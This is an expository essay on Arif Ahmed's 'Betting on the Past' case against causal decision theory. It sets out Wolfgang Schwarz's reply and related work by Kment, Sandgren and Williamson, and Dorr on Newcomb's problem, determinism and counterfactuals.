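# Wolfgang Schwarz's reply to Arif Ahmed's "Betting on the Past"

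## Ahmed's bet and the argument against causal decision theory

Betting on the Past is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given what a person believes and wants. The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed devised it as a counterexample to causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the option with the best expected results, holding fixed what your choice does not affect. In the thought experiment, someone believes that the distant past has already settled what everyone will do, and can bet on what it settled. Ahmed argues that anyone who follows CDT here will take a bet that is certain to lose when they could take one that is certain to win. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who defends CDT, replied in a 2021 post on his blog, *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*.

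Ahmed first presented the case in a 2010 draft, *Causal Decision Theory is false*. The draft became the article *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, which the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science published online in 2013 and in print in 2014. Ahmed presents the case again in chapter 5 of his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

### Two theories and a determined agent

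CDT and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. You can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. On EDT, you should choose the option whose choice would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on choosing it. If you are 95 per cent confident in the prediction, taking one box has an expected value of $950,000 and taking both has an expected value of only $51,000, as Schwarz calculates in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, so you should take one. On CDT, you should take both, because your choice cannot change what is in the opaque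 box, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever it contains.

Ahmed replaces the predictor with determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, the laws and the state of the world long before your birth leave only one thing you can do next. Ahmed assumes that it still makes sense to ask what you should do. The agent in his story is a soft determinist, who believes that people are free even though the past and the laws fix each act. Ahmed doesn't define freedom. He needs only the assumption that if you are free to do either of two things, there is some point in deliberating between them, and a theory of rational choice should yield an answer. Schwarz includes the same assumption in his own statement of the case, so the two don't disagree about it.

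### The bet

Someone offers you two bets that a proposition P is true. If you raise your hand, you take Bet 1, which wins you $10 if P is true and loses you $1 if it is false. If you lower your hand, you take Bet 2, which wins you $1 if P is true and loses you $10 if it is false. Before you choose, you learn that P is the proposition that the past state of the world causes you to choose Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
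|---|---|---|
| Raise (Bet 1) | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Lower (Bet 2) | win $1 | lose $10 |

These are Ahmed's payoffs. Schwarz's retelling mistakenly reverses the second row, so that Bet 2 wins $1 if the proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true.

Let c be your credence in P, that is, your degree of confidence that P is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. P is about the past, and nothing you do now makes a difference to the past. So when you work out what would happen if you raised your hand, and then what would happen if you lowered it, CDT has you use the same c both times:

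Raise: 10c − 1(1 − c) = 11c − 1

Lower: 1c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

Raising is worth $9 more than lowering whatever c is. For example, someone who is 90 per cent sure of P should value raising at $8.90 and lowering at minus 10 cents. The top row of the table is $9 higher than the bottom row in both columns, so decision theorists say that raising dominates lowering.

Under EDT, you use a different probability of P for each option, because your choice is evidence about P. If determinism is true, that evidence is conclusive. If you raise your hand, the past cannot have determined you to lower it, so P is false and you lose $1. If you lower your hand, the past did determine you to lower it, so P is true and you win $1. EDT therefore recommends lowering your hand.

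In a deterministic world, nobody ever wins or loses the $10, yet those two outcomes make the CDT calculation favour raising.

### From the bet to the falsity of the theory

Ahmed's argument from this case has three premises. The relevance premise is that if CDT is true, it is correct about what you ought to do in this bet. The descriptive premise is that, according to CDT, you ought to raise your hand. The normative premise is that you ought to lower it. If all three premises are true, CDT is false.

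The descriptive premise takes the most argument. Ahmed uses a formulation of CDT that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. To find the value of an option A, you take each possible state of the world N, multiply your credence that N would obtain if you did A by the value of doing A in N, and add up the products. The result depends on how we read "would obtain if you did A". Ahmed relies on David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Roughly, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds if Q is true in the possible worlds most like ours where P is true. For ordinary acts, those worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the act. Then a small miracle, as Lewis called it, breaches our laws inconspicuously and just enough to bring the act about, and events follow our laws again afterwards.

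Ahmed gives the example of Richard Nixon failing to press the button on a washing machine. To judge whether the clothes would have been ready an hour later if Nixon had pressed it, we keep history as it was up to the last moment, suppose that one neuron fired that did not in fact fire, and work out what would have happened over the next hour.

Suppose you are going to lower your hand, so that P is true and you will win $1. In the nearest world where you raise it instead, the remote past is the same as ours, and your hand goes up only because some neuron violated the laws of nature. P is therefore still true there, and you win $10. Now suppose you are going to raise your hand, so that P is false and you will lose $1. In the nearest world where you lower it, P is still false, and you lose $10. Whatever you actually do, you would have been $9 better off raising your hand than lowering it. This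 reasoning requires that P's truth depend only on the remote past, and the exact wording of P matters a great deal.

McNamara writes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if the laws are deterministic and anything about the present had been different, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different too. On Lewis's account, the laws would have been violated. Ahmed notes in passing that Adam Elga and Huw Price have questioned whether Lewis's official criteria for similarity between worlds deliver this result, but I doubt that this helps defenders of CDT much.

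The dominance reasoning doesn't depend on a particular theory of counterfactuals. According to *Causal Decision Theory is false*, any theory that deserves the name "causal" must recommend a dominant option when the agent knows that the table's columns are causally independent of its rows.

A causalist might object that the table is misleading, because a soft determinist knows that the $10 win and the $10 loss cannot happen. Without those outcomes, the choice is between losing $1 and winning $1, and CDT favours lowering. Ahmed replies that a follower of CDT cannot exclude them. Before you decide, you give some credence to the hypothesis that you will lower your hand, and so to P. Since raising your hand would not change whether P is true, you must give the same credence to the claim that if you raised your hand, P would be true. That credence is the weight on the $10 win, and it is above zero.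 The reply is fair against Gibbard and Harper's theory combined with Lewis's account of counterfactuals. It has less force against someone who would revise how CDT handles impossible combinations of act and past.

One could also reply that you do influence whether P is true. On the agency theory of causation, which Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended in 1993, causes are essentially means by which an agent can manipulate things, so your choice counts as a cause of the very past that determined it. CDT would then recommend lowering your hand, as EDT does. Ahmed thinks a theory that counts your choice as a cause of that past is no longer about causation, but he does not claim to refute it. He allows readers who accept the theory to conclude that if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

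Ahmed supports the normative premise mostly by appeal to intuition. You can know in advance that everyone who raises a hand in this situation loses a dollar and everyone who lowers it gains one, and a bookmaker could keep taking money from a hand-raiser by repeating the offer indefinitely. Ahmed also redescribes the bet. In the worlds that matter to a causalist, you collect the $10 only if a miracle occurs, so raising your hand amounts to betting $1 at ten to one that the laws of nature will be broken within the next five minutes, when you are certain they won't be. (A companion case, Betting on the Laws, makes the laws themselves the subject of the bet.) On this diagnosis, CDT's mistake is to rank the options by how they do across a range of nearby worlds when you already know how they do in the actual one. It is as if an oracle told you that Federer will win 95 per cent of his future matches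 against Nadal but lose all of those on clay, and you still backed Federer in a clay match because of the 95 per cent figure.

It is less clear how widely people share the intuition. Ahmed reports that everyone who heard the example, in seminars and in pubs, preferred lowering. This included the causalists, who insisted that CDT does not really favour raising. His poll was informal, but it covered both the loose and the precise statements of the bet.

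A causalist can reject the relevance premise by giving up soft determinism and saying that a determined agent makes no free choices for decision theory to assess. Ahmed answers that chancy laws would raise almost the same problem. Suppose the laws make some feature Q of the distant past 80 per cent likely if you lower your hand and 20 per cent likely if you raise it. Raising wins $3 if Q holds and loses $1 if not; lowering wins $1 if Q holds and loses $3 if not. Raising is still $2 better whether or not Q holds, so CDT favours it, but by the conditional probabilities raising loses 20 cents on average and lowering gains 20 cents. A causalist who rejects the premise in this way must therefore hold that evidence for laws of either kind is evidence that CDT does not apply to us, which is a serious drawback for a theory about how people should decide.

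### Schwarz's version of causal decision theory

Schwarz was a friendly opponent. Ahmed thanks him, among others, in the book's preface for conversations or comments, and in 2021 Schwarz worked through the book chapter by chapter on his blog. In the opening post, *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he approves of Ahmed's distrust of metaphysics and of the conviction that decision-makers should see themselves as part of the natural world. He also counts EDT's greater conceptual simplicity in its favour.

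Schwarz is nonetheless a firm two-boxer. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which criticizes a rival theory proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he maintains that you should take both boxes even when you can see what is in them.

Ahmed opens the book's preface with "Causality is a pointless superstition", and thinks defenders of CDT believe in a metaphysically special relation of causation that ought to guide our choices. Schwarz is as sceptical of such a relation as Ahmed is, but denies that CDT needs one. Many well-known formulations of CDT never mention causation. The one he prefers uses subjunctive supposition, which means considering what would be the case if you made a certain choice, rather than what you would learn from having made it.

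His textbook illustrates the difference with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. When we suppose this subjunctively, we ask what would have happened, and conclude that Hitler would probably have used them and might have won the war. When we suppose it indicatively, we add it to what we already know, including that Hitler used no such weapons, and infer that something must have prevented their use, perhaps sabotage. EDT weighs outcomes by their probability on the indicative supposition that you choose an option, whereas CDT uses the subjunctive supposition. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, also treats the two theories as members of one family that differ in how one supposes an option.

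Schwarz says that how to evaluate a subjunctive supposition is a difficult question. As a first approximation, he suggests considering worlds that match the actual world in everything causally independent of your choice, but in which you somehow make the choice in question. Ahmed's case challenges this idea. You have no causal control over the distant past or the laws, yet under determinism the two together entail what you will do. Schwarz had already pointed out in a 2014 post, *Decision-making under determinism*, that you therefore cannot hold both fixed and still vary the choice.

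## How the wording of the bet changes the answer

Ahmed's argument works only if the bet is on something outside your control. Schwarz argues that in most statements of the case, the bet is on something you can control. In those versions CDT recommends lowering your hand, as Ahmed does. Readers agree, and then apply the same judgement to the one version in which CDT might recommend raising it. Schwarz calls this "a trick to lure his readers" into Ahmed's view.

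Three propositions have been used as P. Ahmed starts with DL\*, the proposition that the past is such as to cause you to lower your hand, and calls this version approximate. According to Schwarz, the article then replaces it with DL\*\*, the proposition that the past state, together with whatever the laws of the actual world are, entails that you lower your hand. The book instead uses DL, the proposition that the state of the world long ago, together with S, entails that you lower your hand, where S is a particular, fully specified system of deterministic laws that you have strong evidence for.

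| Version of the bet | Do you control what the payoff depends on? | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| DL\* | Arguably yes | Lower |
| DL\*\*, if "actual" means whichever world you bet in | Yes | Lower |
| DL\*\*, if "actual" always means our world | No | Raise |
| Any wording, if the bookmaker pays by watching your hand | Yes | Lower |
| DL, if the payoff depends on the past itself | No | Perhaps raise |

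### A past that causes you to lower your hand

If the past causes you to lower your hand, then you do lower it, and not by chance. Schwarz suggests that DL\* arguably means only this, in which case you can make it false by raising your hand. Suppose you in fact lower your hand. If you had raised it, the past would surely not have caused you to lower it.

The CDT calculation for Ahmed's payoffs used the same credence in P for both options, which is a mistake on this understanding of DL\*. P would be false if you raised your hand and, given determinism, true if you lowered it. Raising is therefore worth minus $1 and lowering is worth $1, so CDT and EDT agree.

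"Such as to cause" in DL\* might also describe past conditions that lead to a lowered hand under our laws, whether or not a small miracle then interferes. On this reading, DL\* could stay true even if you raised your hand. This is closer to what Ahmed needs, but someone hearing the case for the first time has no particular reason to read it that way.

Schwarz notes that Ahmed never mentions the problem, although Ahmed does move on to a more precise proposition. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed admits that the first description of P is "not quite right". The revised P is about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and refers to laws of nature instead of causes. It also refers to the movement of a hand instead of the choice of a bet, so that Ahmed can explain what P is without mentioning P itself.

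### The laws of the actual world

DL\*\* avoids the word "cause" but introduces "actual", and Schwarz uses another bet to show why that matters. Let Q be the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. A bet on Q wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if it is false. A bet against Q wins $10 if Q is false and loses $1 if it is true.

CDT apparently implies that you should bet against Q, even though Q seems to be a logical truth and betting on it seems to guarantee you $1. Suppose you are confident that you will bet on Q. If you bet against it instead, at least one thing would differ from how it actually is, namely your bet, so Q would be false and you would win $10. Now suppose you are going to bet against Q and lose $1. If you had bet on it, something would again have been different, and you would have lost $10. Either way, you would do $9 better by betting against Q, the same margin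 as in Ahmed's case.

According to Schwarz, the sentence "everything is just as it actually is" expresses two propositions, its 1-intension and its 2-intension. The 1-intension is true at a world if the sentence is true there when we treat that world as the actual one, so it is true at every world. The 2-intension is true at a world if the sentence is true there when "actually" still refers to our world. It is true only at ours, since every other world differs from ours in some way.

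A bet on the 1-intension cannot lose, and you would not do better by betting against it in any possible situation. A bet on the 2-intension is a bet that one completely specified world is the real one, which is usually a terrible bet. The puzzle arises because we hear the offer as a bet on the 1-intension, but use the 2-intension when we ask what would have happened if we had bet the other way. To prevent this switch, Schwarz recommends specifying at the start the worlds where each bet wins and where it loses.

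DL\*\* has the same two readings. Its 1-intension is true at a world if that world's own laws and past entail that you lower your hand. On this reading, DL\*\* is essentially DL\*, so you control whether it is true, and according to CDT you should lower your hand. Schwarz thinks people naturally understand the bet this way.

Ahmed explicitly rules this reading out. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, P refers to our world by a rigid designator, an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible world. P is therefore true at a world as long as that world's state on the chosen Christmas Day, combined with our laws, determines that you lower your hand. Suppose that, under our laws, you will lower your hand if a certain electron was in a certain state on that day. Then P is true at every world where the electron was in that state, even a world where you never exist. Williamson and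 Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, point out that Ahmed also used rigid designators in the published article.

Ahmed assumes that the agent understands all this, because he thinks CDT's advice to people who know some modal metaphysics should be at least as good as its advice to everyone else. He adds that there is nothing wrong with a bet on a proposition containing a rigid term, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocal lenses. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because your bet makes no difference to who Franklin was or what he invented. Williamson and Sandgren observe that reading the proposition rigidly makes no difference for most bets, such as those on the weather or the next prime minister. It does make a difference for DL\*\*, because on Lewis's account of counterfactuals the laws would be slightly different from ours if you chose differently.

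The stipulation largely succeeds in defending the argument's logic. Ahmed points out that the rigid and non-rigid versions of P have the same truth value at the actual world. Lowering always wins and raising always loses on the rigid reading too, so Ahmed can keep to that reading throughout without equivocating.

Schwarz's remark that a bet on the 2-intension of DL\*\* would be highly unattractive seems too strong. Unlike the 2-intension of Q, which is true at a single world, the 2-intension of DL\*\* is true at every world whose past would lead to a lowered hand under our laws. If our laws are S, the 2-intension of DL\*\* is the same proposition as DL.

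The stipulation does less to protect the intuition that you should lower your hand. Suppose you lower it, and consider the nearby world where a small miracle makes you raise it. When people in that world speak of "the actual world", they mean their own, and its laws do not entail that you lower your hand. As they understand the words, DL\*\* is false and you owe a dollar. You win $10 there only if the bet is about the laws of our world rather than theirs.

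Williamson and Sandgren discuss a similar oddity in the companion bet on the laws. Someone in a nearby world correctly denies that certain laws hold there, but loses the bet because those laws hold in our world. Williamson and Sandgren don't think this counts against rigid readings, because when we bet, we ordinarily care about how things actually are. But few people who hear the case in a seminar are likely to have the rigid proposition in mind, so their verdicts are weak evidence about it.

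Williamson and Sandgren regard a bet much like Schwarz's as a counterexample to standard CDT itself. Someone offers you a bet that costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't; if you decline, you break even. Let b be your credence that you will take it. If "actually" is read rigidly, the expected value of taking the bet under standard CDT is 100(1 − b) − 10b, or 100 − 110b, which is above zero unless you are at least about 91 per cent sure that you will take it. So according to standard CDT, someone who rarely gambles should accept the bet, even though everyone who accepts it loses $10. Williamson and Sandgren propose a version of CDT that disregards outcomes you know would violate the actual laws.

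Schwarz's diagnosis also applies to this bet. On the natural reading, the bet loses in every world where you take it, and under CDT you should decline it. A proposition without the word "actual" would suit Ahmed's purposes better.

### How the bookmaker settles the bet

Changing the proposition is not enough if someone still has to find out whether it is true. Schwarz asks how a bookmaker could tell whether DL is true, and so whether you have won. Ahmed suggests that the bookmaker could watch what you do and infer that DL is false if you raise your hand and true if you lower it.

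If the bookmaker settles the bet by looking at your hand, the payoff depends on your hand and not on DL. Suppose DL is true and you are going to lower your hand. In the nearby world where you raise it, DL is still true, but the bookmaker sees a raised hand and takes your dollar. You would lose $1 by raising your hand and win $1 by lowering it, so according to CDT you should lower it, however carefully Ahmed words the proposition.

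Schwarz complains that Ahmed comes to this problem rather late, on page 681 of the article and page 136 of the book, which introduces the case on page 120. *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* has a separate section on the payment mechanism among the objections. According to Schwarz, Ahmed answers that one could use Schwarz's own version of the case, which has no bookmaker. In that version, you strongly prefer DL to be true for some reason, and you also like raising your hand. Nobody has to find out whether DL is true, because you care about the past itself.

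This answer preserves the structure of the original bet exactly. If the truth of DL is worth $11 to you and raising your hand is worth $9, subtracting $10 from every total gives Ahmed's payoffs. If DL is true, you gain $10 if you raise your hand and $1 if you lower it. If DL is false, you lose $1 if you raise it and $10 if you lower it.

Without the bookmaker, though, Ahmed can no longer argue that hand-raisers can be exploited repeatedly. A bookmaker who settled the bet by watching hands would win nothing from followers of CDT, because they would lower their hands. To profit from them, the bookmaker would have to settle the bet from the past, perhaps by reading an ancient record of the state of the world and using S to calculate what follows. That is possible in principle, but such a bookmaker would be much like the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

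### A list of past states

Ahmed's case therefore has to rest on DL, with the payoff depending on the past itself. Schwarz thinks this is the only version in which CDT might recommend raising your hand, but he suspects that even here it gives no verdict at all. He connects this suspicion with the bet on the laws.

Schwarz is not satisfied even with the wording of DL, because readers can easily confuse it with DL\*, especially since nobody has told them what S is. Ideally, the case would replace DL with the proposition that the world 10,000 years ago was in one of a list of possible states. The list would contain every state from which S leads to your lowering your hand, but it would describe those states without mentioning your hand. You would know about the connection with your hand only because you knew what S implies.

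Naming a particular system of laws also makes the outcome slightly less certain, because S might be false. McNamara notes that if you have any doubt about the laws, you must give some credence to the combinations of act and past that they exclude. Suppose that, whichever option you choose, you are 99 per cent sure of S and think DL is as likely as not if S is false. Your credence in DL is then 0.5 per cent if you raise your hand and 99.5 per cent if you lower it. With Ahmed's payoffs, raising loses 94.5 cents on average and lowering gains 94.5 cents. EDT still clearly favours lowering, but raising is no longer certain to lose.

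Ahmed's informal poll is not much help with this version. The people he asked were considering DL\* or the rigid form of DL\*\*, both of which involve being offered a bet. Their agreement that you should lower your hand may have depended on features of those cases that are absent when you simply care about the past.

It may also have been correct, since people can judge the well-worded case rightly even if they were thinking about a badly worded one. McNamara's version meets most of Schwarz's demands, because the proposition concerns only the intrinsic state of the world at a particular past time, and the laws are a particular set of regularities of which you are almost certain. McNamara still finds it clear that Ahmed is right, and considers the other choice "hopelessly self-undermining". But someone is still offering you two bets in that version, so a reader could picture a bookmaker who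 watches what you choose. Schwarz removes the bets altogether, and is inclined to raise his hand because the case looks to him like Newcomb's problem.

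## Whether the bet is Newcomb's problem again

When the payoff depends on DL itself, Schwarz thinks you face Newcomb's problem with the distant past in place of the predictor. DL is in effect a prediction that you will lower your hand. Its truth would be good news, but you can't control it. You control only whether you raise your hand, which you enjoy doing. So it seems you should raise it, just as you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

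Writing each payoff as a sum shows how the two problems match. In Newcomb's problem, you get $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take one box, plus $1,000 if you take the second box. In Schwarz's version of Ahmed's case, you get the equivalent of $11 if DL is true, plus $9 if you raise your hand.

| | Predictor expected one box / DL is true | Predictor expected two boxes / DL is false |
|---|---|---|
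| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Raise your hand | $20 | $9 |
| Lower your hand | $11 | $0 |

In a later post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz says the simplest argument for two-boxing rests on the principle that you should never choose an option when you can identify another that you know would leave you better off. Taking one box leaves you $1,000 worse off than taking both, whatever the predictor did. If your choice makes no difference to DL, lowering your hand leaves you $9 worse off than raising it.

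The proportions are different, though. Suppose the prediction is equally likely to be right whichever option you choose. EDT favours taking one box once that probability exceeds 50.05 per cent, but it favours lowering your hand only above about 91 per cent. Determinism easily makes the prediction that reliable. The payoffs in the bet are also much closer together. If the predictions are always right, two-boxers get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, whereas hand-raisers get $9 instead of $11. Anyone who can accept the first result should therefore have little trouble accepting the second.

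Schwarz isn't sure that this is the right way to think about the case. His intuition about it is weak, but it is the opposite of Ahmed's, and he concludes that the case is not a serious challenge to CDT. A weak intuition can't show that Ahmed is wrong, but the comparison with Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on it. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, think you should lower your hand, and they too call the case structurally analogous to Newcomb's problem. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, also treats the laws as predictors in defending CDT against Ahmed.

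### Ahmed's answers to the comparison

Ahmed anticipated the comparison in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, which includes the objection that the bet is just Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is certain to be right. He replies, first, that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even with such a predictor, whereas everyone he asked would lower their hand. But the people he asked were considering other versions of the bet.

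Ahmed's second reply is that Newcomb's predictor is a fantasy. Only a "space cadet", a term he takes from Richard Jeffrey, could seriously believe that a supernatural predictor had foreseen their choice and rewarded them for it, and it would not matter much if CDT gave such people bad advice. But soft determinists are ordinary people, and a theory of rational choice ought to work for them.

Caring about DL is unusual, even if belief in determinism may be ordinary. Dorr (2016) points out in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* that any claim about the early universe that physically guarantees an everyday fact, such as the absence of a water glass from a lectern, must depend on a huge number of quantities to an enormous number of decimal places. People can't formulate such claims in the language of physics. An agent who longs for the world to have been in one of the states on Schwarz's list is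 therefore about as far-fetched as the predictor. In any case, Ahmed's reply is about how much the case matters and gives no reason to choose differently in the two problems.

In section 5.4 of his book, Ahmed thinks you should see yourself as choosing between whole worlds, which differ in the unknown causes of your choice as well as in its effects. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a decision as a fork in a road, with one past behind us and several possible futures ahead, because the options are more like roads that were separate all along. Usually the differences in the past are microphysical and nobody cares about them. In this bet they determine whether you win, so you should choose the world in which DL was true all along.

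A determinist has to accept part of this picture, since if the laws hold, the worlds where you raise your hand and the worlds where you lower it have different pasts. But it doesn't follow that the better past is a reason to choose the act that goes with it. The worlds where you take one box also mostly differ from the worlds where you take both in what the predictor did yesterday, and a two-boxer already refuses to count that in favour of taking one box. Ahmed derives the picture from EDT, so it shows how an evidentialist sees the case but gives a causalist no independent reason to agree.

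### A past that determines the choice

Perhaps the comparison fails because a predictor only forecasts your choice, while the past and the laws determine it. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Boris Kment develops a decision theory in which this difference is decisive. He starts from the idea that you should hold fixed whatever your decision does not causally affect. Unless causes can work backwards, this includes the past and the laws.

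The CDT calculation for Ahmed's bet violates this requirement. If you are certain of S, you are certain that DL is false if you raise your hand, and you can't influence that connection. But the calculation holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary, so it gives weight to an outcome in which you raise your hand and DL is true.

Kment proposes that you evaluate each option on the assumption that the facts you can't affect are compatible with it. If you are certain that those facts determine your choice, assuming that they are compatible with your raising your hand amounts to assuming that you raise it, so the result is the same as under EDT. If you are certain that they don't determine your choice, the assumption adds nothing, and the result is the same as under CDT. If you are unsure, you take a weighted average of the two. On this account, a determinist should lower their hand in Ahmed's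 bet.

On Kment's account, a determinist should also take one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. So the account doesn't distinguish Ahmed's bet from Newcomb's problem. It gives determinists the same answer to both, and gives convinced indeterminists a different answer to Newcomb's problem. This is a serious drawback for someone like Schwarz, since the usual arguments for two-boxing don't depend on whether physics is deterministic.

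It also makes the advice change abruptly. Suppose you think the predictor is 99 per cent reliable and that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that the past and the laws make one of your options 99.99 per cent likely but don't determine your choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If you then become certain that they do determine it, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that the relevant credences jump as well. Your credence that the box is full, on the assumption that the unaffected facts are compatible with your taking one box, goes from 50 to 99 per cent. This explains how the theory produces the jump, but a two-boxer will still wonder why the last hundredth of a percentage point should matter so much.

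Kment identifies one argument for two-boxing that is hard to apply to Ahmed's bet. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes whatever it contained, so it seems you should take both now. But suppose you are certain of S and learn that DL is true. You then know that the past and the laws rule out raising your hand, and Kment doubts that you could assign any value to raising it. You therefore can't defer to a better-informed version of yourself. The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, however, if you can see the $1,000,000 and are certain that the predictor is never wrong.

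Kment's intuition about the bet is less persuasive. He calls raising your hand self-undermining, because it is like betting that you are not taking that very bet. That description fits the version with two bets, but not the version in which you want DL to be true and like raising your hand, because there you aren't betting on anything and you enjoy raising your hand whatever the past was like. The two versions have the same payoffs apart from a constant $10, so a decision theory should treat them alike, but an intuition about self-undermining bets need not apply to both.

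### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson try to keep two-boxing and still recommend lowering your hand. Under their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, you set aside the outcomes you know to be unlawful, adjust your credences to compensate, and then apply CDT. In Ahmed's bet, that leaves only losing $1 by raising your hand and winning $1 by lowering it. In Newcomb's problem, you may believe that one of the possible outcomes would violate the laws, but you don't know which one, so you set none aside and take both boxes.

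Sandgren and Williamson illustrate the mistake they want to avoid with Simone, who can bet on a proposition about the past. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is 99 per cent sure that it is true, but she also knows that, given the laws, its truth determines that she won't bet. On a simple CDT calculation the bet is worth $9,899.90, although she can only lose by taking it. They think it would be wishful of her to bet, since she could win only if the laws were different.

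Sandgren and Williamson's theory might seem to be EDT by another name, since raising your hand is also conclusive evidence that you won't win the $10. They reply that they exclude the $10 because your beliefs about the laws make it futile to pursue, not because of what you would learn from your choice. This reply is reasonable, because their theory still recommends two-boxing when one-boxing would be much better news.

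Kment's counterexample shows how little this theory changes. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 60 per cent chance of landing tails. Raising your hand is now a bet that DL is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it is a bet that DL is true and the coin landed tails. A winning bet pays $1. If you are certain of determinism and S, you know that hand-raisers win only if the coin landed heads and hand-lowerers win only if it landed tails, so you have a 60 per cent chance of winning if you lower your hand and a 40 per cent chance if you raise it. Yet Kment argues that Selective Causal Decision Theory favours raising. You could lawfully win or lose with either bet, so the theory gives you no reason to ignore either outcome.

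### Certainty and infallible predictors

Schwarz's agent has only strong evidence for S. If you were certain of S, raising your hand would always yield $9 and lowering it would always yield $11. With Ahmed's payoffs, you would lose $1 if you raised it and gain $1 if you lowered it. Raising your hand sounds worse when Ahmed calls it a sure loss, but the only difference is that Schwarz's payoffs are each $10 higher. In both versions, you know before you choose that you will end up $2 poorer if you raise your hand than if you lower it.

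Something similar happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is infallible, since two-boxers are then certain to get $1,000 and one-boxers $1,000,000. Ahmed acknowledges that David Lewis and Jordan Howard Sobel would still favour two-boxing. Someone who agrees with them has already accepted a certain shortfall much larger than the $2 in Ahmed's bet, so the bet gives them no new reason to abandon CDT. It is a stronger objection to the view of those who take both boxes only because the predictor might be wrong.

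Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1984 to treating certainty as special, arguing that a tiny reduction in the predictor's reliability could not change what you ought to do. If he is right, a causalist who would raise their hand when nearly certain of S should also raise it when completely certain. But someone who finds it obvious that you should lower your hand when certain could use the same principle to argue that you should also lower it when nearly certain.

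The theories that agree with Ahmed when you are certain of S give different answers when you have a little doubt. Sandgren and Williamson consider someone who is 99 per cent confident in the connection between past and choice. They report no firm intuitions about this case, and leave open whether you must be certain that an outcome breaks the laws in order to ignore it, or whether it is enough to be sufficiently confident or to know that it does. If certainty is required, you ignore nothing here, so you should raise your hand. Schwarz's agent is in this situation, so Sandgren and Williamson's theory need not disagree with him.

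Kment's account is less sensitive to doubt. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure of S, think that the laws are indeterministic if S is false, and give DL a 50 per cent chance in that case. If you also think you are equally likely to raise or lower your hand, lowering it is worth about 89 cents on Kment's formula and raising it about minus 89 cents.

Sandgren and Williamson remark that if determinism is true, there is always in a sense an infallible predictor in the background. This supports Schwarz's comparison when you are certain of S. But it also means a causalist can't dismiss infallible predictors as too strange to worry about, since the past and the laws would play the same role.

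### A past that would have been different

A causalist who agrees with Ahmed about the bet can instead deny that DL would have been the same whatever you did. Dorr argues that if determinism is true and you had acted differently, the laws of nature would still have held and the past would have been different all the way back, though only microscopically. Neurons are sensitive enough to small changes that a past almost exactly like ours could have led you to move your hand the other way.

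Dorr supports this with the example of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true, deterministic law. Suppose the past would have been exactly the same if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern. Then, if the glass had been there, the law would have been false and Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake. Dorr finds this absurd, since a glass of water should have no bearing on whether Frank is right about physics.

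Lavinia, by contrast, has spent her career defending the claim that the exact state of the early universe, together with the laws, entails that there is no glass on a certain lectern. On Dorr's view she would have been wrong if someone had put a glass there. This is much easier to accept, because her claim is about that lectern. Her claim is also very similar to DL.

If we use Dorr's counterfactuals in CDT, DL would be true if you lowered your hand and false if you raised it, so lowering is worth $11 and raising $9. You should still normally take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the microscopic changes that would have led you to choose differently need not have affected what the predictor wrote down or put in the box. The exception is when the laws and the past guarantee that the prediction is right. Dorr's view thus gives a causalist a reason to treat the two cases differently, because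 DL, unlike an ordinary prediction, concerns the exact microscopic state of the past.

Schwarz objects that lowering your hand would not make DL hold. Dorr agrees that your choice does not cause the past, so we couldn't praise you for bringing about the state you wanted. Nothing good would result from lowering your hand, and the act isn't good in itself, since you would rather raise your hand. Schwarz therefore sees no reason to think it a good choice. Dorr would answer that we should compare how things would be if we chose differently, whether or not our choice would cause the difference. The objection is strongest for those who want to choose acts for what they bring about.

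Schwarz also worries that Dorr's theory gets the case wrong. If DL is like a prediction, you should raise your hand, and accepting a theory on which you should lower it means giving up the reasoning that supported two-boxing.

*Decision-making under determinism* raises a further problem for any theory that keeps the laws and lets the past vary. Suppose you have strong independent evidence for DL, perhaps because God told you. Lowering your hand signals that DL is true, raising it signals that DL is false, and you want to signal the truth. Presumably you should lower your hand. But if S is true and you lower it, then had you raised it, DL would have been false and you would still have signalled the truth. So lowering is no better than raising in any world where S is true. Schwarz adds that in some other deterministic worlds DL is false whatever you do, and raising is better there. It therefore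 looks as if you should signal that DL is false despite your evidence.

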